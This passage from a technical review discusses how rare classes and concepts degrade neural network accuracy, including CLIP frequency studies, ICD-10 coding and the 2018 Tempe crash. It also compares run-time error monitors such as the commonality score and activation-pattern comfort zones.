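Each fifth of ImageNet-LT contains about 200 classes, so chance differences in difficulty should largely average out. These differences matter more in CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, because each fifth has only two classes. From the most common pair to the rarest, accuracy was 92.7%, 82.5%, 67.2%, 77.9% and 58.4%. After correction, the rarest pair reached 82.9%, well above the 74.1% of the second most common pair. The rarest two classes were apparently easy, and their low accuracy before the correction came mostly from the imbalance.

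The correction also worked for groups it had no information about. In a set of clinical photographs of skin conditions, it raised accuracy to at least 69% for every range of skin tones. No range exceeded 63% when the researchers rescaled the network's confidence in the standard way, even with a separate setting for each range. Darker skin was less common in these data, but the groups could also differ in image quality or mix of diseases.

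### How often a concept appears in web data

Developers of large image-text models such as CLIP collect their training data from the web and rarely know how many samples of each kind of object it contains. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and chooses the best match. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the network gets no training on labelled samples for the task, although its training data may include many images of goldfish.

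In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets, which ranged from three million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They searched the captions for each concept's name and used a separate network to detect the concept in the images, counting a pair only if both methods found it. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

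Performance on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its number of training images. For example, if accuracy is 40% for concepts with 1,000 images and 50% for those with 10,000, we would expect 60% only at 100,000, because each equal gain requires ten times as many images. The trend held across different architectures, tasks and training datasets, with a slight dip for some of the most common concepts.

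These results are averages, because Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency before plotting them. Accuracy can vary widely within a group even when the trend between groups is strong, so a concept's count predicts its own accuracy less reliably than the straight lines suggest.

The researchers ran two controls for possible confounders. First, they removed the 50 million of 200 million training pairs that most resembled the test images. Accuracy dropped substantially but the trend remained, so it does not depend only on near-copies. Second, they examined models trained on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts. This control is more informative because a concept that is rare on the web may not be rare in the generated data. If web-rare concepts did badly only because they are hard, counts in the generated data should have been much weaker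 predictors of accuracy, but they still predicted it. Comparing the same concept at several frequencies would provide stronger evidence.

That comparison is hard to make with web collections because concepts that are rare in one are usually rare in the others. Concept frequencies in different collections had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections differ greatly in size and in how their creators filtered them.

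Udandarao and colleagues also built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. This comparison does not separate rarity from difficulty, since a wormsnake resembles other small snakes much more than a goldfish resembles most other ImageNet classes. Among larger models, the gap shrank as accuracy rose, with each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 points on the rare concepts.

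### Later work on concept frequency

Increasing the frequency of rare concepts in training gives better evidence about whether rarity causes errors. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) did this for a CLIP-like model and measured accuracy on ImageNet classes in 25 groups, ordered by how often captions mentioned them. The model was more accurate on the rare groups than a comparison model that had processed twice as many samples, and almost as accurate on the common groups. Both models were tested on the same images, so image difficulty cannot explain the gain. Some common classes still had low accuracy, so frequency alone does not guarantee reliability.

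Other confirmations are more ambiguous. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), two CLIP models did better on animals and objects, which are common in captions, than on emotions and character traits, which are rare in them. But emotions and traits are also harder to see in a photograph. We also cannot tell from the caption counts how many training images showed a sad person whose sadness nobody mentioned.

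In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that failures on rare material also persist in language models and that standard evaluations obscure them. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studies systems that identify which person, place or thing a captioned image refers to. On the 5% of entities with the fewest Wikipedia language editions, an existing model was right 47.6% of the time, while a system that could both reason and look up Wikipedia articles was right 63.9% of the time. Reasoning without the lookup brought no significant improvement on rare entities, which suggests that the models lacked information about them. However, the number of language editions is only a stand-in for training frequency, and an obscure village may also be harder to identify from a photograph.

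An image can be uncommon because it combines familiar objects in a way that no training image does. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on images and captions whose objects had each appeared in training, but never all together. When the models searched for the image that matched a caption, they ranked it in the top ten about as often for new combinations as for known ones. They did slightly worse on new combinations when searching for the caption that matched an image.

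The frequencies of the individual objects predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean. An object with a million training samples and one with 100 therefore have a joint value of 10,000, whereas their ordinary average is about 500,000. This means one rare object lowers expected performance considerably, even if everything else in the picture is common. The result agrees with the theory of Zhou and colleagues, in which a network can handle a new combination if it has learned each part.

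In some tests, accuracy still depends on which concepts appear together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object in generated images that each also showed at least one other concept. The study measured how much more often the concepts appeared together in the training captions than they would by chance. Accuracy differed by 18 percentage points between unusual and usual combinations, and its correlation with this measure was 0.99. A correlation this high must describe averages over many images, because each individual decision is either right or wrong.

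The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because retrieving the right image among the top ten results is easier than correctly naming one object in an image with a distracting second object. Wiedemer and colleagues also required only that the full set of objects be new, so a picture of a dog, a sofa and a trumpet could qualify even if the training data contained many dogs on sofas. The generated images may also explain some of the difference, since unusual combinations may be harder to draw convincingly.

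### Rare diagnoses receive common codes

When a classifier gets a rare input wrong, it usually assigns the input some other label, and which label it assigns matters to anyone deciding which labels to trust. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, studied this with short diagnoses written by Russian clinicians. The task was to assign each diagnosis a code from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases in which the first letter indicates a broad group. The researchers had 8,552 diagnoses for training and 1,511 for testing.

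The system's first stage predicted the correct letter for 77.5% of the test diagnoses. Recall rose strongly with the number of samples for a letter, while precision depended on it much less. For letters with 250 samples or fewer, the system missed more of the true cases and often assigned them to a common letter, so it predicted rare letters too seldom and common ones too often.

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 diagnoses, of which 950 belong to a common letter and 50 to a rare one. It assigns 30 of the rare cases to the common letter and five of the common cases to the rare one.

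| | Common letter | Rare letter |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 950 | 50 |
| Times the system predicts it | 975 | 25 |
| Recall | 99% | 40% |
| Precision | 97% | 80% |

The system misclassifies about 60% of the rare cases, usually as the common letter. Predictions of that letter are right 97% of the time, so the label alone gives little sign of a mistake, and distrusting rare labels would miss most of these errors. To find them, a monitor needs information about the input or how the system processed it.

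The study does not isolate the effect of scarcity, because rare letters may also cover more varied conditions, or clinicians may describe them less consistently. The letter stage compares each diagnosis with 92 reference descriptions from the official classification, four for each of 23 letters, which reduces one possible disadvantage for rare letters. The imbalance enters when the classifier learns from the 8,552 diagnoses. Kopanichuk and colleagues also left out letters with fewer than four samples, so the results don't cover the rarest categories.

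The letter classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that takes similarity values from a neural network as inputs, so the drift towards common labels also occurs outside the output layers of deep networks. The drift persisted despite improvements elsewhere in the system. In the final version, a language model rechecked about a third of the cases, which helped raise accuracy on the more specific three-character codes from 74.3% to 83.2%. Using GPT-5.6 Sol directly on every case gave a slightly lower accuracy of 81.0%. Kopanichuk and colleagues still describe rare classes as the main remaining weakness.

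### The 2018 collision in Tempe

Classification errors on unusual inputs can also cause physical harm. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

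The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system first classified her as a vehicle. According to Fortune's (2019) summary of the NTSB's findings, it then changed its classification several times and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, according to an excerpt from the findings in Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB also found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune).

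The case fits the idea that an uncommon input can get a series of familiar but wrong labels. However, the NTSB did not measure how often people pushing bicycles appeared in the system's training data, or the network's internal activations. Its finding about jaywalking points to a design decision rather than a shortage of training samples. More pictures of people with bicycles might have improved the label, but the rest of the system might still not have predicted that someone would cross there.

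The darkness may also have been a factor, although the NTSB notes that the road was dry and had street lighting. The car's human operator, who could have braked, was looking away from the road. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company had made extensive changes by then, so it is unclear from this whether better training data or a different design would have prevented the misclassification.

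## The commonality score: comparing active neurons with the predicted class

Paterson and Calinescu (2019) proposed the commonality score in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Neural Network Classifiers*. The score is high when an input activates the neurons that are most often active for training samples of the predicted class. A program can calculate it for a single unlabelled input, as a monitor requires. Paterson and Calinescu published a revised version with Chiara Picardi at the AITest conference in 2021.

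### From a table of counts to a score

After training, the developers run every training sample through the finished network again and record which neurons in the penultimate layer are on. They enter the totals in a table called the cumulative activation matrix, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each class:

c(i, j) = number of training samples of class j for which neuron i is on

The table stays small. The digit classifier in the study had 128 penultimate neurons and ten classes, so its table has 1,280 counts. The cat-and-dog classifier had 512 neurons and two classes, so its table has 1,024. More training samples make the counts larger but do not add entries.

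If the network labels a new input x as class j, the score is:

score(x) = sum of c(i, j) over the neurons that are on for x / sum of c(i, j) over all neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, which were active for 900, 800, 100 and 50 of 1,000 training examples of cats. The counts add up to 1,850. If the network labels a new input "cat", the input's commonality score depends on which of the four neurons are active.

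| Neurons that are on | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1,700/1,850 | 0.92 |
| Third and fourth | 150/1,850 | 0.08 |
| First only | 900/1,850 | 0.49 |
| First, second and third | 1,800/1,850 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1,850/1,850 | 1.00 |

The average score of the 1,000 training cats would be 0.79, so a score somewhat below 1 is normal.

The counts come from the true labels of the training samples, but the score uses the predicted label of the new input. If the network classifies an unusual cat as a dog, the score compares the neurons active for that cat with those active for the training dogs. The counts also include training samples that the network misclassifies, whereas Cheng and colleagues record only correctly classified ones.

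### Choosing a threshold

To decide which scores are low enough to flag, Paterson and Calinescu use Tukey's fences, a statistical rule of thumb for finding outliers:

τ = Q1 − k × (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the scores lie below Q1 and three quarters lie below Q3. The constant k is usually 1.5. For example, if Q1 is 0.80 and Q3 is 0.90, the threshold τ is 0.80 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.65.

If scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 0.35% of inputs. In the study it flagged between 3.6% and 3.8%, so the scores have a long lower tail. The rule only defines which scores are unusual, so the developers still have to measure how often the flagged decisions are wrong.

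The method takes the quartiles from the training scores. For the two labelled test sets, however, Paterson and Calinescu found the outliers from box plots of the test scores. This does not use the correct labels, so it gives the method no unfair advantage in detecting errors, but a threshold from the training scores might have flagged a different number of images.

### Error rates among low-scoring images

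The digit classifier was a public example network for MNIST, and the cat-and-dog classifier was an entry in a competition on Kaggle, a data science website. The competition's 12,500 test images had no labels, so Paterson and Calinescu labelled 5,000 by hand and dropped 11 that showed neither a cat nor a dog. They then tested the monitor at run time on 6,934 unused images with a threshold of 0.515, and a person checked every flagged decision.

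| | Digits | Cats and dogs, labelled test set | Cats and dogs, run-time test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 4,989 | 6,934 |
| Flagged images | 356 | 190 | 247 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 39 | 42 |
| Error rate of flagged images | 11.2% | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| Error rate of all images | 0.87% | 10.5% | about 10.5% |
| Share of all errors flagged | 46% | 7% | about 6% |

Nobody labelled the unflagged images in the run-time test, so the last two figures in that column assume the same overall error rate as in the labelled test set. At that rate, 247 randomly chosen images would contain about 26 errors, and someone would have to check 398 to find 42 errors. The difference between 42 and 26 is unlikely to be due to chance.

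On the digits, the monitor flagged 3.6% of the images, which included nearly half of the errors. The user would recheck about nine images for each error found, compared with 115 if they chose images at random. The error rate among the remaining images would be 0.49%.

The benefit was much smaller for cats and dogs. In the labelled test set, more than nine in ten misclassified images had normal scores. A low score justified some extra suspicion, but the error rate among unflagged images was 10.1%, barely below the overall 10.5%, so a normal score gave almost no reassurance.

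Paterson and Calinescu also sorted each labelled test set by score and divided it into ten equal groups. For the digits, the number of errors clearly fell as the score rose, and cats and dogs showed the same general trend. The relationship therefore does not depend on the exact threshold.

### What low-scoring images have in common

The study next tested whether people could recognise rare subclasses among the low-scoring images. About 20 volunteers from the researchers' department, in nine groups, looked at fours, sevens and cats from the test sets. For each kind, they compared the 25 lowest-scoring images with the 25 highest-scoring ones and described features present only in the low-scoring set. The network had labelled all of these cats correctly.

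Eight groups noticed that the low-scoring fours had a closed, triangular top. Six groups noticed a bar across the stem of the sevens, and six noticed that the cats were light in colour. Paterson and Calinescu then checked random training images by eye and found that the features people had noticed in the low-scoring images were less common there.

The volunteers knew that the low-scoring images were supposed to be rare and that their answers would help the researchers collect more like them. This may have encouraged the volunteers to name features that are easy to search for. Some groups gave other answers, including stretched or poor-quality photographs, pictures of only part of a cat, and sevens with the wrong label. A low score can evidently also indicate a bad image or an incorrect label.

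Paterson and Calinescu also tested whether they could find the rare subclass by looking at the network's mistakes. They compared 25 random misclassified cats with 25 random correctly classified ones. Light-coloured cats did not dominate the mistakes, and the researchers could hardly see any difference between the two sets. They conclude that the score was necessary to find the subclass.

The same comparison suggests that light-coloured cats were only a minority of the misclassified cats, though their error rate could still have been high. If they made up 5% of cats and the network mislabelled them twice as often as the average cat, only two or three of the 25 misclassified cats would be light. The first version of the study gives no separate error rate for light-coloured cats, so the volunteers' discovery is good evidence that the score detects an uncommon feature, but not that the feature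 makes errors more likely.

### Adding 705 light-coloured cats

To see whether more samples would help, Paterson and Calinescu searched the web for "white cat" and retrieved 1,000 images. They discarded the unsuitable ones, added the remaining 705 to the 25,000 training images, and trained a new network with the same structure and settings.

| | Original network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| All errors on 4,989 test images | 526 | 484 |
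| Errors on cats | 224 | 222 |
| Errors on dogs | 302 | 262 |
| Errors on the 144 cats with outlying scores in the original network | 19 | 12 |
| Errors on the 46 dogs with outlying scores in the original network | 14 | 14 |
| Images with outlying scores | 190 | 10 |

The number of errors fell by 8%. Almost all of the improvement was on dogs, and none of that came from the low-scoring ones. Among the cats that originally had low scores, the new network corrected nine errors and made two new ones. Errors on the other cats rose from 205 to 210.

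Paterson and Calinescu consider the gain on dogs unsurprising because improving the specificity of one class in a two-class problem improves accuracy for both. But a network can label more dogs correctly without labelling any more cats correctly, so this does not explain the result. The original network may have treated dark fur as a sign of a cat. If so, light-coloured cats would have weakened that association and helped the network classify dark dogs. The study did not test this explanation.

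Chance may also have contributed. The study describes only one retrained network, whereas the York odd/even experiment repeated training 30 times for each digit. Two networks trained on the same data will disagree on some images. If exactly one of them was right on each of 400 images, for example, their error totals would typically differ by about 20 by chance, which is about half the observed difference of 42.

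The 19 cats and 14 dogs add up to 33 errors among the 190 outliers, but the study earlier reports 39. With 33 errors, the error rate would be 17.4% instead of 20.5%. Both rates are well above 10.5%, so the link between low scores and errors holds with either count.

The score seems to have worked better for dogs than for cats, though this comparison is less certain. If half of the test images were cats, the original network mislabelled about 9% of all cats and 13% of low-scoring cats, compared with about 12% of all dogs and 30% of low-scoring dogs. The volunteers had examined only the cats.

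The clearest result is that the lowest-scoring cats were no longer mostly light in colour, and many now had patterned fur or a brown background. Adding samples of a particular kind had raised the scores for that kind. This is better evidence than the original ranking that the score responds to scarcity, because the experiment changed the training data.

However, only ten images had outlying scores in the new network, so the monitor could find at most ten of the remaining 484 errors with the same rule. A drop in the number of outliers therefore does not measure how reliable a network has become.

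### Rare additions compared with random ones

Adding 705 ordinary cats might have produced just as large a gain as adding the light-coloured ones. The study did not test this, but Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) made a similar comparison with data from self-driving cars in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. Their network locates vehicles in laser scans of the surroundings.

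The researchers first trained the network on a tenth of their training recordings, in which people had labelled every vehicle. They then chose 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of those in the other recordings, for people to label, and the network labelled the rest. They kept the number of vehicles labelled by people the same so that they could compare different ways of choosing them.

Jiang and colleagues measured rarity by training a separate model to estimate how densely objects were distributed among the detector's internal values. Objects in sparse areas counted as rare. They checked the results on vehicles at least seven metres long, which made up about 4% of all vehicles. The performance figures below are average precision, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

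| How the researchers chose the vehicles | Large vehicles among those chosen | Performance on regular vehicles | Performance on large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| By rarity | 30.6% | 0.888 | 0.483 |

Training on rare vehicles helped much more than training on the same number of random ones, and it did not worsen results on regular vehicles. Choosing the vehicles the detector predicted to be largest gave a slightly better result on large vehicles (0.498) but a worse one on regular vehicles (0.871). Selecting by a single visible feature, such as size or fur colour, may miss objects that are rare in other ways.

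The Waymo study also separates rare objects from hard ones. More examples should help with a rare object, such as a truck of an unusual shape, but they will not make a car easier to see when it is far away or mostly hidden. The researchers trained five detectors and chose objects on which the detectors disagreed. Large vehicles made up 13.7% of these objects, but 24.6% after the researchers excluded distant objects and those with few laser points. Choosing objects on which the detector had made mistakes was less useful, because many of them were hard rather than rare.

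The volunteers' poor-quality photographs may need rechecking as much as those of the light-coloured cats, but collecting more of them would probably not improve the classifier. Waymo's rarity measure uses the sizes of internal values, so its success does not show that counting active neurons would work as well for choosing training samples.

### No comparison with confidence

Paterson and Calinescu cite Yarin Gal's warning that a network can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high, but they do not compare their score with softmax confidence. A simple test would be to count the errors among the 356 digits with the lowest softmax confidence. If there were 40 or more, the commonality score would be no better at selecting misclassified digits in a set of that size, although it might find different errors.

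Some overlap is likely, because when the neurons that usually support a label are inactive, the class score and the confidence will often be low too. The commonality score would be most useful for images where other neurons produce the same label with high confidence, as with photograph B in the cat-and-dog example. The study does not report how many errors are of this kind.

### Unusual extra neurons

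An input that turns on every neuron has a score of 1, even if no training sample ever did so. In the four-neuron example, adding the seldom active third neuron to the usual pair raises the score from 0.92 to 0.97. Because turning on another neuron can never lower the score, the monitor can detect when commonly active neurons are off, but not when rarely active ones are on. It will also tend to give higher scores to inputs that turn on many neurons.

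Counting how often each neuron was off would solve this problem. In the example, the third neuron was off for 90% of the training cats and the fourth for 95%. We can then average how common each neuron's state, on or off, was among the training cats. An input that turns on only the first two neurons gets (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.95)/4 = 0.89. An input that turns on all four gets (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05)/4 = 0.46.

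In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) developed a more detailed measure of this kind. They define a neuron's state by its value and its influence on the output, rather than only by whether it is on or off, and estimate how often similar states occurred in training. They cap this frequency so that extremely common states do not dominate, then average it over all neurons. Unlike the commonality score, the measure does not limit the comparison to training samples of the predicted class.

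The results also suggest that the penultimate layer may be the wrong layer to use. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting foreign images was 0.58 with neurons from only the last of four groups of layers and 0.87 with neurons from all four. The choice mattered much less for CIFAR-10, where the figures were 0.93 and 0.95.

These tests cover foreign images but not errors on familiar classes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) warns that very good results on foreign inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the best monitor for detecting errors. The review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the methods it presents do not handle familiar kinds of input that the network mislabels.

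The review also describes a monitor that counts neurons with uncommon activity. For each class, developers select the neurons whose values always stay on one side of zero and set limits for those values. The monitor counts how many of these neurons have values outside their limits for a new input, so it can flag neurons that are unexpectedly on or unexpectedly off.

### Unusual pairs of neurons

The commonality score also does not reflect which neurons are on together. Suppose 500 training cats turn on neurons 1 and 2, and the other 500 turn on neurons 3 and 4. Each of the four neurons has a count of 500, so each training cat scores 0.5. A new input that turns on neurons 1 and 3 also scores 0.5, although those two neurons were never on together in training.

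Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, proposed a measure that detects such pairs:

rate(n, m) = training inputs with both n and m on / training inputs with n on

In the example, the rate for neurons 1 and 2 is 1, and the rate for neurons 1 and 3 is 0. A monitor can count how many low-rate pairs are on together for a new input. This requires a much larger table, with 262,144 rates for 512 neurons, compared with 1,024 counts for the cat-and-dog classifier.

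The researchers calculate the rates for all classes together. A pair that is common in dogs and never occurs in cats may therefore be treated as ordinary when the network labels an input "cat". Their measure adds information about pairs but omits the comparison with the predicted class.

Myllyaho and colleagues tested it on four networks that classified pictures of clothing. They left one class, either ankle boots or shirts, out of each network's training data. Unusual pairs were much more common for pictures from the missing class than for other pictures. They were also more common for wrong decisions on familiar classes than for correct ones, but this difference was smaller and statistically weaker. The researchers doubt that counting unusual pairs is enough by itself to detect individual errors.

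## Monitors that store the activation patterns of each class

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed a monitor that stores whole activation patterns, so it can detect combinations of neuron activations that never occurred in training. The commonality score cannot detect these combinations because it treats each neuron separately.

### The argument for distrust

The reasoning behind the monitor has two premises and a conclusion:

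1. The evidence that the label "cat" is reliable comes from labelled samples that produced certain activation patterns, which the developers have recorded.
2. A new input got the label "cat" with a pattern that is not in the record.
3. That evidence therefore does not cover this decision.

An unrecorded activation pattern removes a reason to trust the label, but it is not evidence that the label is wrong. Similarly, if engineers have tested a bridge only with vehicles of up to ten tonnes, a 20-tonne lorry may still cross it safely, but the tests don't show that it will.

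A program can check the second premise exactly. Whenever the monitor raises a warning, the record lacks a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify for cars than a statistical detector, because claims about a statistical detector may fail when the road differs from the test data. But the certainty applies only to the record, and the record for cats includes only training cats that the network labelled correctly. A pattern missing from it may have occurred often among dogs.

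The first premise is more doubtful. It assumes that the on/off pattern captures whatever makes a decision reliable, but a neuron that drops from 0.01 to zero changes the pattern and hardly affects the output. Developers can also get evidence about decisions with unrecorded patterns from the validation images, which are labelled and kept out of training. Some of these images will have unrecorded patterns, and the developers can count how many of those the network got right. In the digit experiment described below, it got 89% of them right, which suggests an error rate of about 11% for such decisions instead of the usual 1.2%. Both figures may not apply if the inputs in deployment differ from the validation images.

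### How the comfort zone works

For each class, the developers store the activation patterns of the training images that the trained network correctly assigns to that class. These patterns form the comfort zone with radius 0. A zone with a larger radius γ (gamma) also includes every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. When a new input arrives, the monitor raises a warning if the input's pattern is outside the zone of the predicted class.

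Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the 1,000 correctly labelled training examples of cats produced the pattern "on, on, off" 900 times and "on, off, off" 100 times.

| Radius γ | Patterns in the comfort zone | Patterns that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on, on, off; on, off, off | the other six |
| 1 | the same two, plus off, on, off; on, on, on; off, off, off; on, off, on | off, on, on; off, off, on |
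| 2 | all eight | none |

With γ = 2, the monitor can never raise a warning. The zone would be the same if "on, off, off" had occurred once instead of 100 times, so one correctly labelled image of an unusual cat is enough to make its pattern familiar. This fits Feldman's theory, in which a network can learn about a whole group from a single sample, but the monitor also gives one mislabelled image as much weight as hundreds of typical ones.

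Listing all the patterns in a zone soon becomes impractical. In a layer of 40 neurons, each pattern has 40 neighbours that differ in one neuron and 780 that differ in two. Cheng and colleagues therefore store each zone as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions about single neurons. In the example with γ = 1, the monitor accepts the pattern if the first neuron is on. If it is off, the monitor checks the third neuron and raises a warning if that one is on. The diagram omits the second neuron because its state makes no difference. Each lookup checks a neuron at most once, so it stays fast however many patterns the zone contains.

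Decision diagrams become unwieldy beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the largest gradients, which measure how much the class score changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. In the penultimate layer, the gradient is usually the neuron's weight in the class score. The cat-and-dog classifier in the first section had a cat score of h1 + h2 + 2 × h3 + h4, so h3 would rank first and the other three would tie. This tie can be misleading because h1 can change which label wins, while h2 and h4 cannot, since each adds the same amount to both the cat and dog scores.

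### Results on digits and stop signs

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits, and they monitored a layer of 40 neurons. The other recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in a layer. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Radius γ | Flagged images | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors flagged |
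|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | unknown |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | unknown |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | unknown |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | unknown |

On the digits, a wider zone made each warning more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor missed more errors. If the validation set was the usual 10,000 images, which fits the percentages, the network made 119 errors. The monitor flagged 82 of them with γ = 0 and 19 with γ = 2. With γ = 2, the other 100 errors had patterns inside the comfort zone of the wrong label, so a familiar pattern gave little extra assurance. The error rate was 1.01% among unflagged images and 1.19% overall. With γ = 0, the rate among unflagged images fell to 0.40%, but someone would have to check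 about nine flagged images for each error found, instead of three.

The stop-sign results look better, but they may depend on very few images. Cheng and colleagues do not give the size of the set. The published percentages fit a set of 240 images, though multiples of 240 would fit as well. If the set had 240 images, the monitor flagged 79 with γ = 0, including eight errors, and 11 with γ = 3, including six errors. Widening the zone would then have removed 68 warnings, only two of which were for errors. However, six errors in 11 flagged images are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

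Cheng and colleagues also recommend using validation images to choose the radius γ, and they report their results on validation images. The results at the chosen radius therefore probably look somewhat better than they would on new images. The researchers describe a third use, in a program that picks out the vehicle directly ahead on a motorway, but give no figures for it.

The monitor may be more useful for detecting a change in the inputs than for judging single decisions. With γ = 2, the digit monitor raises about 60 warnings per 10,000 images. If that number rose to 300, developers could tell without labelling any images that something had changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest using such a rise as a sign that the network in a car needs an update.

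### New patterns are normal in large networks

The main objection to the monitor is that an unrecorded pattern may not be unusual. Ji and colleagues noted that if the pattern includes all the neurons of a deep network, almost every new image falls in an activation region with no training sample. Even with only 21 neurons, a third of the stop-sign images had unrecorded patterns, and Cheng and colleagues accept that the zone with γ = 0 may have been too narrow.

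This problem is worse for rare classes. A class with 50 training samples can contribute at most 50 patterns to its record, so even its easy members will often produce patterns that are not in the record. The warning then reflects the short record rather than anything odd about the input.

The usual solution is to compare patterns less strictly, which works surprisingly well on the digits. With γ = 2, each training image adds at most 821 patterns, so 60,000 images add at most about 49 million. That is only 0.0045% of the 1.1 trillion patterns that 40 neurons allow, yet 99.4% of the validation images fell inside the zones. New digits evidently produce patterns close to those of the training digits, so the fact that an image falls outside the zones carries some information.

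A monitor can also compare patterns less strictly by ignoring neurons whose states vary within a class. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, using a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. Their pattern for a digit includes a neuron only if it was in the same state, on or off, for at least a set share of that digit's training images. They counted how many of 10,000 test images matched the patterns. The table adds up their counts for the ten digits.

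| Share of training images that must agree on a neuron | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

Lowering the required share adds more neurons to the pattern, and each one is another condition that an image must meet. With the 100% rule, nearly all test images matched, even though the network had 1,024 neurons. Matches with another digit's pattern are not necessarily errors, because one image can match the patterns of two digits.

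Geng and colleagues also tried a network with 2,568 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. They found no pattern under the 100% rule, presumably because no neuron was in the same state for every training image of a class. Photographs of one kind of object vary far more than drawings of one digit, so it is harder to find a pattern that covers ordinary images but excludes odd ones.

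### Allowing for small changes in the input

When Cheng installed monitors in a vehicle on a laboratory race track, slight changes in daylight could trigger false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a version that allows for such changes when developers build the record of activation patterns.

For each training image, a program calculates the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could take if every pixel changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. It records the neuron as on if both values are above the threshold, off if both are below, and either if the range includes the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0, a neuron with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 must be on, but one with a range of −0.1 to 0.4 may be on or off. The monitor therefore never raises a warning for an image whose pixels are all within Δ of those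 of some training image.

Cheng's version enlarges the comfort zone more selectively. It allows a neuron to switch only if a small change in the input might cause it to, whereas a radius of 2 allows any two neurons to switch, including those that are firmly on.

In a preliminary test with a network that planned the vehicle's path from camera images, the new version reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. It detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give ten images per second as a realistic rate for automated driving. At that rate, the old version would raise a false alarm every 16 seconds on average and the new one every 80 seconds, which is still far too often for a car to brake each time. Cheng found that some monitors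 raised no false alarms but also few warnings of any kind.

Cheng's version can also store more than one binary digit for each neuron. Two digits can represent four ranges of values, such as 00 for the lowest and 11 for the highest, which can distinguish a neuron at 0.01 from one at 10. But Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that counting differences between patterns then no longer makes sense. The neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two digits, while 01 and 11, which are further apart, differ in one.

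### Recording wrong decisions as well

Other monitors store the range of each neuron's values instead of its on/off state. The ranges for a class form a box, with one dimension for each neuron. A single box can include a lot of empty space, so *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) sorts the training samples into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It also draws boxes around the samples that the network wrongly assigned to the class.

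Their worked example has two neurons and six training samples that the network labelled "class 1". The values here are rounded.

| Group | Neuron values of the samples | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, first cluster | (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16) | 0.08 to 0.22 by 0.06 to 0.16 |
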